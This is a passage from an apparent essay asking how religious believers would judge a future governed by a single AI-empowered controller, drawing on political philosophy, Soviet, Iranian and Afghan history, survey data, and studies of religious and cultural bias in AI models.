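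But Rawls was writing about democracies, in which believers and unbelievers share power as equals. A devout citizen who accepts a neutral state can still vote, stand for office and help change the law. Under a controller, the same citizen has only the controller's promise that toleration will last.

Catholic writing on AI has focused on this problem of power. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warned about a few companies controlling the main uses of AI. Pope Leo XIV went further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical released in May 2026. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), he warned that AI could widen inequality and weaken democracy. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that he compared the AI race to the Tower of Babel, an impressive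 achievement that concentrates power. A Catholic who agrees with him would have reason to object to any single controller, even one that was Catholic or treated the Church well.

Many believers also think that whole societies have duties to God. Pope Leo XIII taught in 1885 that states, like individuals, must worship God publicly. The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that everyone has a right to religious freedom, but added that this did not change the traditional teaching on societies' duty to the true religion. The Protestant philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argued that many believers think their faith should guide their politics as much as their private lives, so asking them to keep it private means asking them to give up part of it. The belief that faith should guide politics is common in countries such as Indonesia, where most people would let the Quran override the will of the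 people.

A secular person can reply that God would hardly want worship from a government that doesn't believe in him. That is a good reason for a secular controller not to stage official prayers, but it also means that no secular controller, however generous, could give these believers what they think society owes God.

The fate of other people's souls is probably the hardest problem for the optimist. Suppose 100 billion people live under the controller over the centuries and only a fifth accept a certain faith. A member who thinks everyone else is damned will see a future in which 80 billion people suffer the worst possible fate, and no amount of wealth or health could make up for it. Many believers hold gentler views. Judaism doesn't require non-Jews to convert, many Hindus believe a soul has many lives in which to progress, and some Christians think God will save everyone in the end.

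John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) offers a reply that many believers accept. Locke, a Christian, argued that force can change what people say but not what they believe, and that only sincere belief can save them. Many Muslims cite the Quran's statement that there is no compulsion in religion. If belief can't be forced, missionaries need the freedom to preach, which a tolerant secular controller would allow. The present world also looks terrible to anyone who thinks that all unbelievers are damned, since no religion has even 30% of humanity. Such a person should perhaps compare the controller's future with the likely alternatives. That future might be better than they are if missionaries could preach freely in countries that now ban them.

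### Children, schools and AI tutors

Most religions expect parents to pass on their faith, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights commits states to respect parents' freedom to have their children taught religion and morals according to their own convictions. Tolerant democracies disagree about what this requires. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Germany and Sweden ban home education in nearly all cases, including for religious reasons. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from German Christian parents who wanted to teach their children at home, and accepted that Germany had an interest in preventing "parallel societies".

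The secular case for such limits rests on the child's freedom. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", so parents should not close off choices their children would have as adults. A girl who leaves school at 14 may find it hard to become a doctor, whatever she later believes. Her parents may answer that an upbringing that treats every religion as an option also closes off a way of life, because few people can acquire a deep traditional faith as adults.

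Rawls would require much less of schools than Feinberg's principle might. He wanted them to teach children their basic rights, including that leaving their religion is not a crime, but not to teach that any particular view of life is best. He conceded that even this might turn some children towards secular or individualist views, and that a fair society may have to accept the result with regret. The optimist's second premise is therefore ambiguous. A controller that gives devout parents all the freedom they want may deny their children freedom, but some parents will find it intolerant if it protects the children.

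Even complete freedom for parents would not guarantee that a faith survived. If all groups had the same fertility and Christianity kept its recent net loss of 11.6% per generation, the number of Christians relative to everyone else would fall to about 29% of its starting level after ten generations and 8% after 20. These are the author's calculations, and real rates of loss would almost certainly change. Islam would hold steady under the same assumptions, because nearly as many people join as leave.

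People who had left Christianity would probably be content and think nothing had gone wrong. Today's Christians might still regard the near disappearance of their faith as a disaster. So whether religious people would consider this future good depends partly on whether we ask the believers alive now or the smaller number who would exist later.

The controller's technology could influence what children believe without any ban on religion. If children took most of their questions to an AI system, the way it usually answered would matter a good deal. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI models on 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage, addiction and honesty. An answer got full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The models mentioned religion less often than Americans expected, and the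 gap was larger for practical troubles, such as a failing marriage, than for abstract questions about death or meaning.

The researchers, most of whom work at religious universities, write that "Secularism is not necessarily neutrality". Their results probably exaggerate the general pattern, because they surveyed 1,125 Americans about 343 questions and kept the 150 on which the models fell furthest short of people's expectations. People in less religious countries might not expect religion in the answers. Still, a child who asks how to cope with a grandfather's death and hears about friends and therapists, but never about prayer, may learn to turn to other people for help rather than to God.

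AI models do not simply favour unbelief, though. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with messages from an imaginary user who had belonged to one group for life and now felt drawn to another. The messages covered every ordered pair of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and GPT 5.4, itself one of the 20 models, rated how encouraging each reply was. On average, the replies were most encouraging about joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and least encouraging about leaving them. They were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. No model openly urged the user to convert, and the preferences differed from model to model. A Muslim parent might not trust a tutor that never mentions God, or one that speaks more warmly of Sikhism than of Islam. A tolerant controller could let each community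 choose its own AI tutor, but that would raise Feinberg's worry about closed upbringings again.

### Technologies that a tradition forbids

The Catholic Church rejects in vitro fertilisation, and Orthodox Jews avoid using electrical devices on the Sabbath. A tolerant controller would force neither group to change, but keeping their rules could still become harder. If most parents chose embryos for health and intelligence, or most workers had implants that connected them to AI, families who refused on religious grounds could end up sicker, poorer and less able to take part in public life than their neighbours.

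A rich secular controller could answer much of this by guaranteeing everyone an income and keeping human doctors and teachers for those who wanted them, so that people could refuse a technology without becoming poor. Religious people also welcome plenty of technology. *Antiqua et Nova* describes scientific and technical skill as a gift from God, and warns against particular uses, such as treating AI as a substitute for God.

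Money helps less when believers think other people's use of a technology wrongs someone. A Catholic who regards an embryo as a human being will object to laboratories that discard embryos, even if no Catholic uses them. If the controller's technology made embryo selection universal, far more embryos could be discarded than today, and the future would look worse to her for that reason. A promise to leave believers alone cannot satisfy this external preference, because it concerns what other people do.

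### How much believers would mind

The optimist can accept all these losses but argue that they matter little to most religious people compared with family, health and peace. Some surveys support this. When Pew asked Americans in 2017 what gave their lives the most meaning, 40% chose family and 20% chose their religious faith. In 2021 it asked people in 17 rich countries and territories to describe in their own words what made their lives meaningful. About 15% of Americans mentioned religion or spirituality, but no more than 5% did anywhere else. For most people in those places, a future with flourishing families and free worship would probably be good.

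None of the 17 countries was in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Where nearly everyone considers religion very important, as in Ethiopia, the premise is much less likely to hold. But someone who calls religion very important may be thinking of their own prayers or of God's authority over everyone, and a tolerant controller would protect only the first. The figures from Silver and colleagues on religious texts and the law distinguish the two somewhat better. Hardly any Swedes would put scripture above the will of the people, but most Kenyans and Bangladeshis would. The optimist's third premise therefore looks right for Sweden and doubtful for Bangladesh, although people who want religious law at home may not mind its absence elsewhere.

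Devout people can live well under a government that doesn't enforce their faith. The US constitution forbids an established church, and in a 2019 Pew report 36% of actively religious Americans described themselves as very happy, compared with 25% of those with no religion. But the happiness question was about their own lives, and a happy churchgoer can still believe that her country is heading for ruin. American churchgoers also have a say in their country's direction, which they might not have under a controller.

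The argument is strongest as a claim about believers' own lives, which could well be longer, safer and freer than now. As a claim about how believers would judge the whole future, it probably holds for most religious people in Europe, and for many elsewhere whose faith is mainly personal practice. But people who think that God has claims on every society, or that unbelievers are lost, could find the same future pleasant to live in and still consider it a failure.

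### What the Soviet Union closed, banned and taught

A secular controller might not be tolerant. Rawls thought that keeping a whole society loyal to a secular philosophy would take oppression, just as keeping it loyal to a religion would. The best-documented example is the Soviet Union, which tried to replace religion with atheism for most of its existence.

In 1918 the Bolsheviks issued a decree that took the churches' buildings and land and ended religious teaching in ordinary schools. A much stricter law in 1929 allowed registered congregations to worship in approved buildings but forbade them to run charities, study groups or activities for children. Parents could still talk about God at home, but believers had almost no lawful way to build a community.

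The Russian Orthodox Church had roughly 50,000 churches before the revolution. By 1939 only a few hundred were still open within the Soviet borders of the time. The state tore down the others or turned them into warehouses, clubs and museums of atheism. Its police shot tens of thousands of clergy. The state also closed most mosques, synagogues and Buddhist monasteries, and abolished Islamic courts.

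The League of Militant Atheists, which claimed more than five million members in the early 1930s, held lectures and published magazines against religion. After the Second World War, the Soviet state promoted secular ceremonies for weddings and births, and from 1964 university students had to take a course in "scientific atheism".

Soviet officials also tried to enforce women's equality. In 1927 the Communist Party began a campaign urging Muslim women in Central Asia to take off their veils in public. Many did, and male relatives and neighbours attacked or killed large numbers of them. Veiling became a sign of loyalty to Islam and the nation, and the campaign may have strengthened the custom for some years. A controller who shared the campaign's aims could reasonably worry about using the same methods.

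Persecution changed religious practice faster than belief. The 1937 Soviet census included a question about religion at the height of the terror, when admitting belief was dangerous. About 57% of those aged 16 and over who answered it said they were believers. Stalin suppressed the results and had several census officials arrested. During the Second World War he let the Orthodox Church elect a new patriarch, mainly to rally support, but Nikita Khrushchev closed thousands of churches again between 1958 and 1964.

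### Belief after communism

About 25 years after communist rule ended, Pew interviewed more than 25,000 adults face to face in 18 countries for *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* (2017). The results suggest that atheism had mixed success.

| Country | Years under communist rule (approximate) | Believe in God | Religion is very important in their lives | Favour legal same-sex marriage |
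|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 70 | 99% | 50% | 3% |
| Poland | 45 | 86% | 29% | 32% |
| Russia | 70 | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Estonia | 50 | 44% | 6% | 23% |
| Czechia | 40 | 29% | 7% | 65% |

The length of communist rule explains little of the difference in how religious Georgia, Russia and Czechia are. Georgia and Russia spent about the same time under the same atheist state, yet Georgians are more than three times as likely as Russians to call religion very important. Czechia was communist for a shorter time and was never part of the Soviet Union, but it has by far the fewest believers, and 72% of its people have no religion.

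National history probably explains more. Georgians and Poles had long seen their churches as defenders of the nation against foreign rulers. Many Czechs associated the Catholic Church with the Habsburg empire, and more than a million left the Church in the years after independence in 1918, three decades before the communists took power. In Pew's survey, 81% of Georgians said being Orthodox was important to being truly Georgian, but only 21% of Czechs said the same about being Catholic. Persecution seems to have done the most lasting damage where the tie between church and nation was already weak.

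Russia shows how far religious identity can recover without religious practice. The share of Russians who call themselves Orthodox rose from 37% in 1991 to 71% in 2015, but only about 6% of them attend church every week. Some of those who returned may have wanted a national identity more than a religion. Others may believe sincerely but have never learned the habits of worship, because their parents and grandparents could not safely teach them. In *The Plot to Kill God* (2008), the sociologist Paul Froese judged the Soviet experiment in secularization a failure because so few people adopted atheism as a conviction, but a priest might consider it a success because Russia's Sunday services are mostly empty.

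State atheism did not produce liberal views on sex either. Only 5% of Russians favoured same-sex marriage, and the Soviet Union had made sex between men a crime in 1934. A person who suffered under Soviet atheism would have gained few of the personal freedoms that Western secular people associate with leaving religion.

Germany offers a closer comparison, because the communists ruled only one part of a country with a shared language and history. In *Beliefs about God Across Time and Countries* (2012), Tom Smith of the University of Chicago reported that 52% of people in the former East Germany said they did not believe in God, compared with 10% in the former West. Around 1950, about nine in ten East Germans still belonged to a church. This suggests that a determined state can cause a large and lasting loss of faith in some places. But the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger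 Woessmann (2020) found that, even before the war, Protestants in the future East Germany took less part in church life than those in the future West.

The Soviet case shows that a state that enforces secularism can destroy most public religion within 20 years, and that belief can survive in private for decades. It doesn't establish how much of the later decline came from persecution, because people were also moving to cities, staying in school longer and living through famine and war. It is also a poor guide to how believers would react to a milder controller who only banned religious schools, because Soviet believers were reacting to terror and poverty as well as to atheism.

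The religious revival in Georgia offers little reassurance about how religion would fare under a controller with advanced AI. Soviet police could not listen in every kitchen, and many grandmothers had children baptised in secret, but AI systems could watch nearly every home. Churches also had a chance to reopen because communist rule ended, whereas a controller who ran the whole future might never give them one.

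### The values that AI models express

A secular controller might rely on AI systems to write school lessons or to judge what believers would accept, so the systems' leanings matter. Researchers have measured these leanings by giving models questions from the World Values Survey. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated family very important and religion not very important. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 mostly small or older models and could place ten on the Inglehart-Welzel map. All ten fell in the self-expression half, which is associated with more tolerance of homosexuality, but only six fell in the secular half. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1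 answered most like people in the United States and Chile and least like those in Egypt and Myanmar. Models are thus more consistently liberal about personal choice than they are secular. Their exact positions on the map mean little, since a friendlier or more combative prompt could move a model by as much as the distance between some countries. One model refused to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality.

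AI models can describe believers better than the answers they give by default suggest. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models how someone from a given country would answer, which brought the models' answers closer to real ones on religion than on any other topic. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 40 countries. The models placed most countries roughly where surveys do, but three of them made countries too liberal on personal choice, and their picture of a country was on average four to seven years out of date. Retraining a model to fix such errors can move them to other groups. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) retrained a Polish model on the groups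 it represented worst, and the largest errors shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. A controller could use such a model for a first guess at what devout people would accept, but it would be better to ask them.

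## How a religious controller's future would look to everyone else

About three-quarters of the world's people name a religion, so a religious controller might seem closer to most people than a secular one. Many believers would also distrust a ruler without faith. In the World Values Survey, most Egyptians and Filipinos expressed distrust of politicians who don't believe in God.

But that question didn't specify which God the politician should believe in, whereas a controller would have a particular religion. In Nigeria, for example, most Muslims but few Christians would let the Quran override the will of the people. A Nigerian Christian might well prefer an atheist who left churches alone to a Muslim who wrote the Quran into law.

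No religion includes even 30% of the world's people, and the largest ones have rival branches. A Catholic controller would belong to the same church as about 17% of humanity, and a Shia controller would belong to the same branch of Islam as about 3%.

### Where religious rules match public opinion

The table compares Catholic and mainstream Islamic rules on each behaviour with the average share of people across Pew's 25 countries who called it morally unacceptable in 2025.

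| Behaviour | Catholic teaching | Mainstream Islamic teaching | Average % calling it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | Forbids it | Forbids it | 75 |
| Gambling | Allows it in moderation | Forbids it | 51 |
| Having an abortion | Forbids it | Forbids it in most cases, though some scholars allow it early in pregnancy | 41 |
| Homosexuality | Forbids sexual acts | Forbids sexual acts | 35 |
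| Drinking alcohol | Allows it in moderation | Forbids it | 30 |
| Getting a divorce | Forbids remarriage afterwards | Allows it | 19 |
| Using contraceptives | Forbids it | Mostly allows it | 14 |

A controller who enforced all of either religion's rules would offend a great many people, including followers of the other religion. No country in the survey had a majority against contraceptives, for example, and most people outside a few countries see nothing wrong with drinking.

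The majority argument is stronger on abortion and homosexuality, which most people in the 25 countries call unacceptable when the countries are weighted by population. A conservative Christian or Muslim controller would be closer to most of these people on both questions than a liberal secular one would. But it could still disagree with many members of its own religion, since most Kenyan Christians think abortion is wrong and few Swedish Christians do.

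Nearly everyone disapproves of adultery, so that disapproval gives a religious controller no advantage over a secular one. It also doesn't show that people want the law to punish adultery. Majorities in India and South Korea condemn affairs, yet the top courts of both countries struck down their adultery laws in the past dozen years, and neither country has restored them.

The belief that religion matters is perhaps the most useful one a religious controller would share with most people. Such a controller might take more care over burial grounds, fasts and holy days than one who thought them pointless. But it would also take religious error seriously. An atheist may find a statue of the Buddha harmless or beautiful, while a strict monotheist may think it tempts people into idolatry, the worst of sins. In 2001, the Taliban blew up two giant Buddhas that had stood in Afghanistan's Bamiyan valley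 for about 1,400 years.

### Toleration for religious reasons

A controller could also have religious reasons for leaving unbelievers alone. *Dignitatis Humanae*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 declaration on religious freedom, teaches that people have a duty to seek the truth about God and can do so only freely. Their dignity as persons therefore gives them a right not to be coerced, which they keep even if they never seek the truth. On this point the declaration goes further than Locke, who wouldn't tolerate atheists because he thought they had no reason to keep their oaths.

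The Sudanese-born legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im makes a similar case for Muslims in *Islam and the Secular State* (2008). He argues that a person can be a Muslim only by conviction, and that when a government enforces Islamic law, people obey the state rather than God. A devout Muslim controller who agreed with him would keep religion out of the law for the sake of Islam.

Official religions can be mild in practice. The British king heads the Church of England and its bishops sit in Parliament, but English atheists can do almost everything that English Christians can. They can also vote for a party that would end the Church's privileges, which they couldn't do under a controller.

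Religious toleration may not cover everything that secular people care about. *Dignitatis Humanae* protects worship and belief within the limits of public order, which includes public morality. A Catholic controller could allow every religion and still ban abortion to protect the fetus, and a woman who wanted to end a pregnancy would be unlikely to consider that controller tolerant.

The declaration also condemns dishonourable persuasion in missionary work, particularly of poor or uneducated people. If a controller's AI systems could out-argue any human, almost everyone would be as vulnerable to persuasion as uneducated people are now. The controller might then convert most of the world without threatening anyone, and secular people could reasonably doubt that the converts had chosen freely.

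### When eternity is at stake

Some Christian thinkers have defended force out of concern for people's souls. Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, at first opposed using the law against the Donatists, a rival Christian church. He changed his mind in the early 400s, partly because his home town had joined the Catholics out of fear of imperial laws and its people later seemed glad they had. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that if rulers may execute counterfeiters, they may execute persistent heretics, who corrupt the faith that gives life to the soul. He did not think rulers should force Jews and pagans who had never been Christian to convert.

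Belief in eternal stakes makes this reasoning hard to limit. A controller who thinks damnation is a billion times worse than life in prison would consider a life sentence worthwhile if it raised the prisoner's chance of salvation by more than one in a billion. If the controller thinks damnation is infinitely bad, any increase would be enough. Nothing that dissenters suffered on earth could outweigh it, so evidence of their suffering wouldn't change the controller's mind.

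But however high the stakes, force could help or harm. Prison might make people hate the faith or pretend to believe. If it lowered their chance of salvation by even one in a billion, a controller who cared about souls would have a further reason not to use it.

Locke thought that force couldn't produce sincere belief. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690 that moderate penalties could work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Augustine's account of his home town seems to support Proast. He wrote that its people gave up Donatism for Catholicism out of fear of imperial laws, but later came to detest Donatism. Locke's claim is also weaker if a controller lasts for centuries, because children who had never heard of another faith might sincerely believe the official one.

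Locke had another argument that doesn't depend on how belief works. Every ruler thinks their own religion is true, so if rulers may enforce the true religion, each will enforce their own, and most of them will enforce a false one. When there are many rulers, at least some people may live under the true religion. A single controller that was mistaken would lead everybody astray, and the eternal loss could be as great as the eternal gain it hoped for. A controller with any doubt would have to weigh both, though one that was completely certain would ignore the risk.

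Other religious views would give a controller less reason to force anyone to convert. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali argued around 1100 that God's mercy would cover most people who had never heard a true account of Islam. The Second Vatican Council taught that people who don't know the Gospel through no fault of their own can still be saved. A controller who accepted either view might still fear for people who had heard the message and rejected it.

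### Iran's laws since 1979

Iran's government has enforced religious law for more than 45 years. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini and his supporters gave senior clerics the power to overrule elected politicians. Under the constitution, a council of six clerics and six Muslim jurists checks whether new laws agree with Islam (Karimi, 2023, *Iran*, report for the US Law Library of Congress).

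By 1983, Iranian law required women to cover their hair in public. Under the penal code, a woman who doesn't can face up to two months in prison or a fine. The government also lowered the marriage age for girls, which is now 13, and ended a woman's right to divorce her husband, according to *Part 3*, a United States Institute of Peace guide to Iran's laws on women. Courts can still grant a wife a divorce on limited grounds. Impact Iran, a coalition of human rights groups, notes that the law also makes the husband head of the family. A daughter inherits half as much as her brother. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, reports that a divorced mother loses custody of her children if she remarries while their father is alive.

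In Iran, a person who leaves Islam can face the death penalty, even though the penal code doesn't mention apostasy. Judges may apply Islamic law on matters the code doesn't cover, according to Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *Apostasy in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Prosecutors rarely bring the charge. Article18's *Apostasy never codified in Iranian law ‘due to international pressure’* reports that the state has executed one Christian convert for it, Hossein Soodmand in 1990. Article18 campaigns for Iranian Christians, so its count leaves out Muslims who became atheists or joined other religions. Even a rarely used charge can discourage people from saying openly that they have left Islam.

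Enforcement can fall hardest on members of the ruler's own religion, as Iran shows. Christians, Jews and Zoroastrians there have five seats in parliament, follow their own rules on marriage and may drink in private, while a Muslim who drinks faces 80 lashes. These three minorities are still far from equal, since a non-Muslim can't become president and a non-Muslim man can't marry a Muslim woman. But they have legal recognition, which Baha'is and converts from Islam lack.

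### What Iranians tell different pollsters

Surveys give very different pictures of how religious Iranians are. In spring 2020, World Values Survey interviewers spoke with 1,499 Iranians face to face, and 97% said they were Muslim. That June, more than 50,000 people answered an anonymous online survey by GAMAAN, a research foundation based in the Netherlands. Only 40% called themselves Muslim, according to Utrecht University's *Fundamental changes in religious beliefs among Iranians*. The surveys were too close together for a change in opinion to explain the gap.

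Among GAMAAN's respondents, 78% believed in God and only 9% called themselves atheists, according to an article by its researchers that Informed Comment (2020) republished. Another 8% chose Zoroastrianism, Iran's main religion before Islam, which the researchers took mostly as a sign of national pride.

The gap is much smaller on compulsory hijab. The main evidence comes from GAMAAN, from telephone polls by the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM), and from an Iranian Culture Ministry poll leaked to BBC Persian. The CISSM figures for 2024 are in *The Raisi Period* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay 2024), and those for 2025 are in CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSIW) summarises the leaked poll in *Official Government Poll*.

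| Poll | What it asked | For the rule or its enforcement | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAAN, online, June 2020 | Should the law require hijab in public? | 15% | 72% |
| Culture Ministry, leaked in 2024 | "All women must wear the hijab" | 41% | 45% |
| Gallagher and colleagues, telephone, March 2024 | Should women who don't wear hijab be confronted? | 42% | 55% |
| CISSM, autumn 2025 | The same question | Not given in the summary | About 67% |

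In the 2024 telephone poll, about 80% of Iranians thought women should wear the hijab, but only a little over half of those people wanted the norm enforced. Of all respondents, 42% wanted women who didn't wear it to be confronted, and 38% thought it was better not to confront them. Only 17% said women should have more liberty in what they wear. Men and women gave similar answers.

Support also fell when the question described a penalty. Only 25% approved of police fining drivers and impounding cars when someone inside wasn't wearing the hijab. In the Culture Ministry's poll, 46% said they disapproved of women going without the hijab but didn't interfere, and another 38% had no problem with it.

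### Which Iranian polls to trust

GAMAAN thinks fear distorts telephone and face-to-face polls too, so since late 2022 it has mostly found respondents through VPNs, tools that many Iranians use to reach blocked websites. Each VPN invites a random selection of its users, who answer anonymously. GAMAAN then weights the results so that respondents from underrepresented groups, such as rural women, count for more.

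*Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports on GAMAAN's June 2026 survey of 31,450 people inside Iran, a sample that needed heavy weighting. Before weighting, 77% of respondents were men, 95% lived in towns or cities and 68% had been to university, compared with 26% of the literate population. Weighting can correct the balance of men and women or of town and country, but it can't correct for VPN users being less religious than other people of the same age, sex and education, or for the most dissatisfied users being the most eager to answer.

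To check its sample, GAMAAN repeated four questions from the World Values Survey. In both surveys, 78% of people called work very important, and the figures for family and friends differed by about five points. But 69% called religion very important in the World Values Survey, compared with 22% in GAMAAN's. Maleki points out that religion is the only sensitive topic of the four, which suggests that fear distorted the answers people gave face to face in the World Values Survey.

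That is a reasonable reading, but the check can't prove it. Secular and devout Iranians probably care about work and family about equally, so a sample with too many secular people would also match on those questions and be inaccurate only on religion. In the six years between the two surveys, the government crushed two waves of mass protest and Iran fought a war with the United States and Israel, so some people may also really have turned away from religion.

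CISSM's pollsters dial random landline numbers, which can reach people who would never use a VPN. Gallagher and colleagues tested whether fear affected people's answers by using a list experiment, which lets people reveal a view without stating it. When asked directly, 13% of respondents expected Iran's constitution and system of government to change significantly within ten years, compared with 17% in the list experiment. CISSM's *Methodological Note* (2026) reports that in a 2021 survey, only about 3% of respondents followed the government's line on every question.

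These tests make it less likely that most respondents were reciting official views. But the list experiment asked what people expected to happen, which is safer to admit than wanting it, and it didn't ask about religion. Someone who feels free to complain about prices may still not tell a caller that they have left Islam. Iran International has argued that a 60% response rate in an earlier poll by the same company was implausibly high, and the 2024 poll's rate was 52%. Iranians may be more willing to talk to pollsters than people elsewhere, but some may have been afraid to hang up, and those people would probably be afraid to answer honestly too.

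The Culture Ministry's poll is useful because it probably errs in the opposite direction from GAMAAN's. A ministry of the Islamic Republic has no obvious reason to exaggerate opposition to the hijab rule, and frightened people would tend to give it the official answer. Yet more respondents opposed the rule than supported it. Actual opposition is probably higher than the ministry's 45%, though it could be well below GAMAAN's 72%. How many Iranians are still religious is much less certain.

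In the same poll, 73% of Iranians agreed that religion must be separate from the state, up from 31% in 2015. CISSM found in 2025 that about three-quarters wanted policymakers to take religious teachings into account. Some Iranians may hold both views, perhaps because they want politicians whose conscience is shaped by Islam but don't want clerics in charge.

A devout person might find the rise from 31% to 73% the most worrying figure. If it is roughly right, most Iranians want less religious government after decades of it, as An-Na'im's argument would predict, though other causes, such as education, the internet and a failing economy, could explain much of the change. Some Iranians seem to have become intolerant of religion in turn. According to The Washington Times (2020), 43% of GAMAAN's respondents thought no religion should have the right to seek converts in public.

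Enforcement has weakened too. Kaviani reports in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that patrols have largely vanished from the streets and uncovered hair is now common, although the law remains. The authorities still punish businesses. Karimi and Lister (2026) report in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* that at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran had to close on one day in July for serving unveiled women. Karimi and Lister suggest that the government is wary of a wider crackdown while it deals with the war and the economy.

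Iran's judiciary chief, Gholam-Hossein Mohseni Ejei, has called for stricter enforcement of hijab rules because "nudity" in the streets distresses religious people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*. He is appealing to external preferences, which are preferences about how other people live, and Hart's objection to laws based on onlookers' distress applies to his argument too.

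### Girls' schools in Afghanistan

The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in August 2021 and soon closed secondary schools to girls, who must now leave after grade six. In December 2022 they closed the universities to women. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, estimates that 2.4 million girls are missing secondary school (Associated Press, *2.4 million Afghan girls shut out of secondary school*, 2026). A few older girls have found other ways to study, as *Beyond the Ban* (Bjelica, 2026) describes, but most girls see little future beyond family life.

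Most Afghans supported girls' education before the Taliban returned, and most still do. In the Asia Foundation's 2019 survey, which interviewed thousands of people in person across the country, more than eight in ten said women should have the same opportunities in education as men. When UN Women surveyed more than 2,000 Afghans door to door in 2025, 92% said it was important for girls to continue their schooling.

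Fear or politeness can't easily explain both results. In 2019, the government and its foreign donors favoured girls' schools, so some people may have exaggerated their support. By 2025 the authorities opposed the schools, and people had good reason to keep their support quiet. UN Women's campaigning against the ban could have influenced some answers. But AFP's *Torment of Afghan fathers as daughters deprived of education* (2026) describes even deeply religious fathers in despair over the ban, and reports that the Taliban justify it by their interpretation of Islamic law.

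Afghans are far from liberal in other respects. In a 2013 Pew report, 99% of Afghan Muslims wanted sharia as the country's official law, and 79% of those who did favoured the death penalty for leaving Islam. Yet most Afghans reject the best-known rule that the Taliban have introduced in the name of Islamic law. People who tell a pollster that they want religious law are probably thinking of their own idea of it, and a controller could easily mistake their answers for support for whatever its own clerics recommend.

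### How far the rulers are from other Muslims

The Taliban's distance from ordinary Afghans depends on the issue. Most Afghans disagree with them on girls' schooling. On apostasy, the Taliban may be close to majority opinion, at least as it was in 2013. They may also be close on dress, since only 30% of Afghan Muslims in the Pew report thought a woman should decide for herself whether to wear a veil. In Iran, the telephone polls suggest that most people share the rulers' view of how women should dress but not their wish to enforce it. GAMAAN's figures suggest that many don't share the view.

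Both governments are further from the views of Muslims elsewhere. In the Pew report, about 90% of Muslims in Turkey and 79% in Indonesia said women should decide for themselves about the veil. Iran and Afghanistan are now almost alone in requiring all women to cover their hair. Afghanistan is the only country that bans girls from secondary school. Ahmed al-Tayeb, who heads al-Azhar in Cairo, one of the most respected centres of Sunni learning, said in 2022 that closing universities to women contradicted Islamic law. In January 2025, the Taliban's deputy foreign minister, Sher Mohammad Abbas Stanikzai, said publicly that the ban on girls' education had no basis in Islamic law.

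Muslims who reject the Taliban's rules can point to about 50 other Muslim-majority countries where girls go to secondary school. If a controller with the Taliban's views ran the whole world, there would be no such countries, and the scholars of al-Azhar would be subject to the controller they wanted to criticise.

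## Whether separate communities or bargains could satisfy both sides

A controller could keep some of the world's variety by letting communities make their own rules. It could also let people with different values bargain with one another, or try to work out what everyone would want after thinking for much longer. Most of the philosophers who developed these ideas were thinking of a world with many centres of power, and the ideas work less well under a single controller.

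### Communities that anyone may leave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a "framework for utopias". He thought people differ too much for one kind of society to suit them all, so they should be free to found whatever communities they like, even very strict ones, as long as nobody has to join or stay. One town could forbid divorce and alcohol while the next allowed both. A central authority would settle disputes between communities and protect the right to leave.

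Nozick distinguished utopians by what they want from other people. Some only want their own kind of community to exist, and his framework suits them well. Missionaries want everyone to join but will only use persuasion, so they can accept the framework even if the results disappoint them. Imperialists are willing to force people to join, so they will reject the framework. Surveys don't show how many people belong to each type, because Pew's questions on religious law concern only the respondent's own country.

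The political theorist Chandran Kukathas went further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He compared a free society to a group of islands whose inhabitants live by different moral codes and tolerate one another. The authorities would not try to make each island liberal or fair. Nozick thought children must somehow learn about other ways of life, but Kukathas wouldn't require communities to prepare children for life outside. He accepted that some communities would treat their members badly, but he thought a state with the power to correct them all would be more dangerous. Such a state could be wrong about justice and nobody could escape it, which is also a strong argument against having a controller at all.

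The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), examined how group rights can conflict with women's equality. Many religious and cultural rules concern marriage, sex and the home, so a group that governs its own affairs is largely governing women and children. The people who speak for it are often older men. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argued that the right to leave such a group is least useful to those who need it most, because girls in these groups often get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn to put their families' wishes first. Many women also want to stay in their religion and have equal standing within it.

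Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, describes a wider debate about the risks to *internal minorities*, who include children, LGBTQ+ people, members of lower castes and the poor as well as women.

### A girl who is free to leave but can't imagine it

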